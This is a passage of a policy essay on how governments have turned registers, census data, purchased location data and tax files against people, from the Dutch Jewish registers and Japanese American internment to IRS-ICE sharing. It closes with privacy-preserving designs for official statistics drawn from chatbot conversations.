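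By October 1941 Lentz's office had counted 140,001 people whom the German rules classed as fully Jewish. Clerks marked each person's card with a J and attached a clip to make it easy to find. In 1942 the municipalities sent current addresses to the German office that organised the deportations, and the Amsterdam police used addresses to take thousands of people from their homes in the evenings.

It is harder to say how many more people died because of the registers. Tammes compared 21 countries and regions that Germany occupied or that collaborated with it. Where officials had registered Jews before deporting them, the share killed ranged from 18 per cent in Bulgaria to 92 per cent in the Greek town of Kavala. Of the four places without registration, more than 90 per cent of Jews survived in Denmark, but at least 90 per cent died in each of the other three. Survival also varied greatly between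 Dutch municipalities, although all of them had carried out the registration. It was highest in the province of Zeeland, where officials had started early.

The comparison cannot really establish Tammes's conclusion that registration by itself had no significant effect. In Eastern Europe, as he points out, Jews often lived close together, and local people or police identified them, so the killers could do without lists. The lists may have mattered much more in the Netherlands, where most Jewish families had lived among their neighbours for generations. Because every Dutch municipality registered its Jews, differences between municipalities can only show that other things mattered too. Griffioen and Zeller emphasise that the German police had almost complete control of deportations from the Netherlands, and that networks for hiding people developed later there than in Belgium and France.

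Jewish refugees in the Netherlands died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, and Seltzer and Anderson attribute this to refugees avoiding registration. But research using the municipal lists, which Tammes (2017) reviews in *Surviving the Holocaust*, found that in the bigger cities foreign Jews were more likely to survive than Dutch Jews even among those who had registered. German Jews could more easily get temporary exemptions from deportation, and refugees may have had a clearer idea of what the Nazis intended.

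The registers made the deportations easier to organise, but the Dutch case is a weaker argument for keeping governments ignorant than it first appears, because the occupiers lacked the fact they most wanted and obtained it by decree within months. Private lists were also vulnerable. In Rome in October 1943, the SS officer Theodor Dannecker worked partly from a membership list that the occupiers had stolen from the Jewish community. Destroying records could delay deportations. Italian forces destroyed their lists of Athens' Jews when they withdrew in 1943, so the Germans had to order a new registration, and they did not deport Jews from the city until March 1944.

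### The census and Japanese Americans

US law allowed the Census Bureau to use answers to the 1940 census only for statistics. Two days after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the bureau began publishing counts of people of Japanese ancestry. In January 1942 it gave the military on the West Coast counts for census tracts, which are areas of a few thousand people, and it later supplied maps showing how many lived on each block. In late February it sent Calvert Dedrick, one of its most senior technical staff, to San Francisco to help the army remove some 120,000 people, most of them US citizens, to camps.

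The tables and maps contained no names. Seltzer and Anderson call such figures "mesodata", meaning totals for areas small enough that officers can use them to find people. Suppose that 40 of the 100 residents of one block belong to a group, and only one of the 100 on the next block does. Officers who know this can find 40 of the group's 41 members by searching only the first block. Kenneth Prewitt, who ran the Census Bureau from 1998 to 2001, explained the use of the wartime counts in much the same way to LAist, a Los Angeles news site.

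The Census Bureau denied for decades that it had also released names. Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II* reports that Anderson, a historian, and Seltzer, a statistician, found evidence that it had. The bureau had no record of a release, so they searched the files of its parent department. In March 1942 Congress passed the Second War Powers Act, which suspended census confidentiality. On 4 August 1943 Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau asked for the names and locations of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. The Secret Service was investigating an alleged threat to President Roosevelt, although the man who had made it was already in hospital with schizophrenia. The bureau supplied the information within seven days.

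Seltzer took the speed as a sign that such requests were routine, but the files show no release of Japanese Americans' names from other parts of the country. The Washington list also came more than a year after the army had begun removing Japanese Americans from the West Coast, where it mostly posted notices ordering them to report. The bureau's tables helped the army plan the removal, but nobody has shown that it would have failed without them.

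The bureau broke no law in 1943, because Congress had changed the law. The Los Angeles Times (2007) reported that the bureau had helped lobby for the change. Before the act existed, the bureau's director, J. C. Capt, had already indicated he was willing to let defence officials check confidential information on individuals. Seltzer and Anderson think that in the cases they studied, fear and ideology usually mattered less than career opportunities and professional zeal. Capt, Dedrick and Lentz were all respected in their fields. A safeguard that depends on the good character of expert staff may therefore fail when those staff are eager to help.

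### Buying what police would need a warrant to demand

The Fourth Amendment generally requires police to get a judge's warrant before a search. For decades American courts held that this protection didn't cover information people had given to a company, such as the phone numbers they dialled or their bank records. The Supreme Court made an exception in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating robberies had ordered phone companies to hand over records of the masts that Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected to, which logged his location about 101 times a day. The Court ruled that obtaining seven days of these records was a search, because they gave a detailed picture of a person's life and people who carry a phone can hardly avoid creating them.

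The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) extended protection for phone location records to much shorter periods. The case involved Google's Location History, which recorded the positions of users' phones about every two minutes. The government argued that two hours of this data was too little for obtaining it to count as a search, but the Court disagreed. It compared location records to emails and documents, which people reasonably regard as their own even when they are on Google's servers.

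Both cases were about police demands. When an agency buys similar data, government lawyers argue that it has not searched anyone. Kitchen reports in *The Business of Knowing*, an essay for the Hoover Institution, that the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) acknowledged in January 2021 that it bought Americans' phone locations. The DIA argued that it needed no warrant because it was paying for a service, not legally compelling anyone to provide it. It also said that staff had received permission to search the American data only five times in two and a half years.

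Kitchen adds that the Department of Homeland Security, the IRS, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration have bought commercial data on similar reasoning. Within Homeland Security, Immigration and Customs Enforcement and Customs and Border Protection bought phone location data from a broker called Venntel. In 2023 the department's inspector general found that they had begun using such data without completing the required privacy reviews. In a letter published in January 2024, the National Security Agency acknowledged buying records of Americans' internet connections, though not the content of their messages.

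Kitchen supports government purchases of commercial data, with more oversight. He argues that rival governments are studying whole populations and that private firms now hold much of the best information on them, so an intelligence service without access to it would fall behind. This argument supports buying data about foreign countries better than it supports letting immigration officers look up where someone in Chicago spent the night.

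The legal argument for letting agencies buy such data is weaker since *Chatrie*. The Court objected that officials could reconstruct anyone's movements from a database, and they can do the same with a database they buy. But the case did not raise the question of purchases, so agencies can still argue that the ruling does not cover them. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have required a court order for many such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it.

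Leaving data with companies therefore protects people only if the company refuses to sell the data or does not keep them. In 2018 police sent Google 982 warrants for data on phones that had been near a crime scene, and in 2020 they sent more than 11,000. In July 2025 Google moved Location History from its own servers to users' devices, and it told the Supreme Court that it could no longer answer such warrants.

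### Tax files and immigration officers

A government department can also get personal records from another department. The IRS has almost everybody's address, largely because employers and banks must report people's income. After the Watergate scandal in the 1970s, Congress made tax information confidential, with exceptions. One lets an agency ask for a person's address for a criminal investigation unrelated to tax. The agency must supply the person's name and an address, so it can ask only about people it has already identified.

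In 2025 the IRS agreed to give ICE addresses on this basis, and that summer ICE requested the addresses of about 1.28 million people at once. The IRS verified 47,289 of them, about 3.7 per cent. Bloomberg Government's *IRS Defends ICE Data Sharing on Appeal, Despite Disclosure Error* (2026) reports that the IRS admitted wrongly adding address details for fewer than 5 per cent of those matches, in cases where ICE's information was incomplete. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly counted "approximately 42,695" violations, about nine in ten of the matches, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement*. The counts seem to differ because the IRS looked for cases in which it had filled a gap, while the judge asked whether ICE had met the legal condition for a request. She wrote that under the IRS's system ICE could have entered "Don't Care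 12345" as an address and still received the real one, according to Thomson Reuters.

In February 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington declined to block the IRS-ICE agreement itself, because the tax code allows the IRS to disclose an address on a valid request, as the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* explains. On 8 September the court upheld a preliminary order that stops the agencies from carrying out the agreement as they had done. FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* (2026) reports that the judges objected to software processing requests in bulk without individual review, and found that this "indisputably contravenes" the code. In another case, before an appeals court in Boston, the government argues that the IRS must share addresses whenever it receives a valid request.

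The confidentiality law limited the damage. The IRS's system could match most addresses only if ICE already had them, and the courts stopped further exchanges. But ICE had received the addresses months before the first court order against the exchange, in November 2025, and the appeals judges accepted that unlawful disclosures are difficult or impossible to remedy.

Courts have given benefit records less protection. In June 2025 the Supreme Court let staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, use Social Security files while a lawsuit over their access continued. That December a federal judge in California let immigration officers have addresses and other basic details from Medicaid files in the states that had sued to prevent it, but he continued to block access to more sensitive health information.

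These cases should worry anyone who wants the law to require companies to report records that name people. ICE could ask about 1.28 million people in one summer because the IRS had already collected their addresses for another purpose. If the law had also required chatbot companies to report which users asked about visas or asylum, officials could have searched those records too.

The longer a file exists, the greater the risk that a government will abuse it. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that a government willing to do so comes to power. The chance that this happens at least once in 50 years is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent. The 1 per cent is invented, and many records lose their value well within 50 years. Still, deleting records protects people better than a policy on their use, because a later government can change the policy.

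### Separating statistics from surveillance

Statisticians have several ways of learning about a population without telling officials about particular people. The oldest is a law that keeps people's answers confidential. American census staff who disclose someone's answers now face up to five years in prison. In 1980 FBI agents arrived at a census office in Colorado Springs with a warrant to seize forms. Staff held them off until senior officials reached a settlement, and the bureau says no confidential answers got out.

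Congress has also extended census confidentiality to the copies of census forms that companies keep. It did so in 1962, a year after the Supreme Court ruled that the government could demand the copy a paper company, St. Regis, had kept in its files, although the law protected the bureau's copy. A law that made AI companies report statistics could also protect the working files they create to comply.

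Governments can suspend such laws, as the United States did in both world wars. During the First World War, the Census Bureau gave courts, draft boards and the Justice Department personal information on several hundred young men.

#### Publishing only totals

Totals hide individuals if the groups are large enough, but the maps of 1942 show that they can expose a whole community. Differential privacy does not prevent this, because noise that hides one resident still leaves a count of 40 at about 40. In 2002 the Census Bureau gave the Department of Homeland Security neighbourhood figures on Arab Americans. The figures were already public, so the bureau had not broken confidentiality, but the news caused an outcry in 2004. Statisticians can protect groups by publishing figures only for large areas, but those figures are less useful to a town deciding where to put a clinic.

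Governments can also choose not to record sensitive information. After the war, the Dutch removed religion from both the census and the population register. French law has long restricted computer records of people's racial origins, religion and political opinions. But some minority groups in Britain and the United States have campaigned for more detailed questions, because they need the figures to prove discrimination. Leaving the questions out would protect these groups from a hostile government, but it would also make it harder for a friendly one to help them.

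#### Sending the question to the data

Researchers can also run their analysis where the records are already stored. OpenSAFELY, a British system for studying family doctors' records, has worked this way since 2020. Researchers write and test their programs on made-up patient records. The programs run on the computers that already store the real records, and staff check the resulting tables before releasing them. The system publishes a log of the programs it runs. Its first large study used the records of 17 million adults to study who was most likely to die of COVID-19, and no researcher took away a copy. Anthropic's 2026 pilot with outside researchers was similar, except that the company held the data, ran the analysis and decided what to release.

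Police have identified people by sending questions to the company that holds the data. In the *Chatrie* case, they asked Google about phones within 150 metres of a robbed credit union. Google searched its own data and supplied an anonymous list, then more detail on some of the phones, and finally three users' names. Leaving data with the company therefore protects individuals only if the rules forbid answers about them. Someone must also have the power to refuse questions about groups, such as which neighbourhoods have the most people asking about asylum.

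#### Giving the records to somebody independent

An independent custodian can hold either the records or the key that links them to names, so that neither the company nor the government controls both. Seltzer and Anderson describe a survey whose designers stored the answers, the names, and the links between them in three separate files. The designers kept the file of links in a foreign country, where domestic courts could not order anyone to produce it.

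Keeping records abroad does not always protect them. Boston College, in Massachusetts, recorded interviews with former paramilitaries from Northern Ireland and promised to keep them secret until the speakers died. British police asked the American authorities for the recordings in 2011, and US courts ordered the college to hand some of them over. The people who keep the records must also be willing to refuse. Lentz, the custodian of the Dutch registers, helped the German occupiers design a better list than they would have made themselves.

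### Applying the designs to chatbot conversations

Removing names protects chatbot users less than it protects people in a payroll file, because a conversation may mention the user's employer, town and illness. Officials who want statistics have little reason to receive the conversations. To find out how many bookkeepers use AI, for example, they need monthly totals for large regions. The companies already publish figures for countries and US states, which would not help an officer find anyone. A table counting conversations about abortion or asylum by postcode would be much more like the maps of 1942.

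Some questions seem to require names. If three companies report a combined 80 million users at work, officials can remove the people counted more than once only by matching the customer lists, and the matched list would name everyone who uses AI at work. An independent custodian could do the matching without names:

1. The companies agree on a secret key, which they do not give to the custodian or the government.
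2. Each company runs its users' email addresses and the key through the same one-way formula. This turns each address into a code that nobody can reverse without the key, and the same address always produces the same code.
3. The companies send the custodian only the codes. If the 80 million codes include 55 million different ones, about 55 million people use at least one of the chatbots.
4. The custodian publishes the number and deletes the codes.

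Anyone with both the key and the codes could test known email addresses to find out who uses AI, so the custodian has to delete the codes immediately. People who use different addresses for different chatbots would count twice, but a small survey could estimate how many people do this.

Estimates of suicidal conversations need a different arrangement, because someone has to check what the software has flagged. Independent clinicians could read a random sample inside the company, under a statistical confidentiality law. Reading 300 flagged conversations would let them estimate the share of false alarms to within about six percentage points. Officials would receive the corrected estimate and the error rates, and the conversations would stay inside the company.

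Officials might instead want the names, so that somebody could check on them. At one false alarm per thousand users, OpenAI would have wrongly named about 800,000 people a week in October 2025. Statisticians can correct a total for that many false alarms, but they cannot tell which names are wrong without reading each conversation.

All these arrangements assume that the AI company has the only copy of a user's conversations. The Supreme Court's comparison of location records with emails suggests that American police would need a warrant to demand conversations from the company, but the text can leave a user's computer in other ways. In December 2025 security researchers reported that Urban VPN, a free browser extension with about six million users, had been copying users' conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and other chatbots and sharing them with an affiliated data broker. A law that governed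 only what AI companies give officials would leave an agency free to buy such copies.
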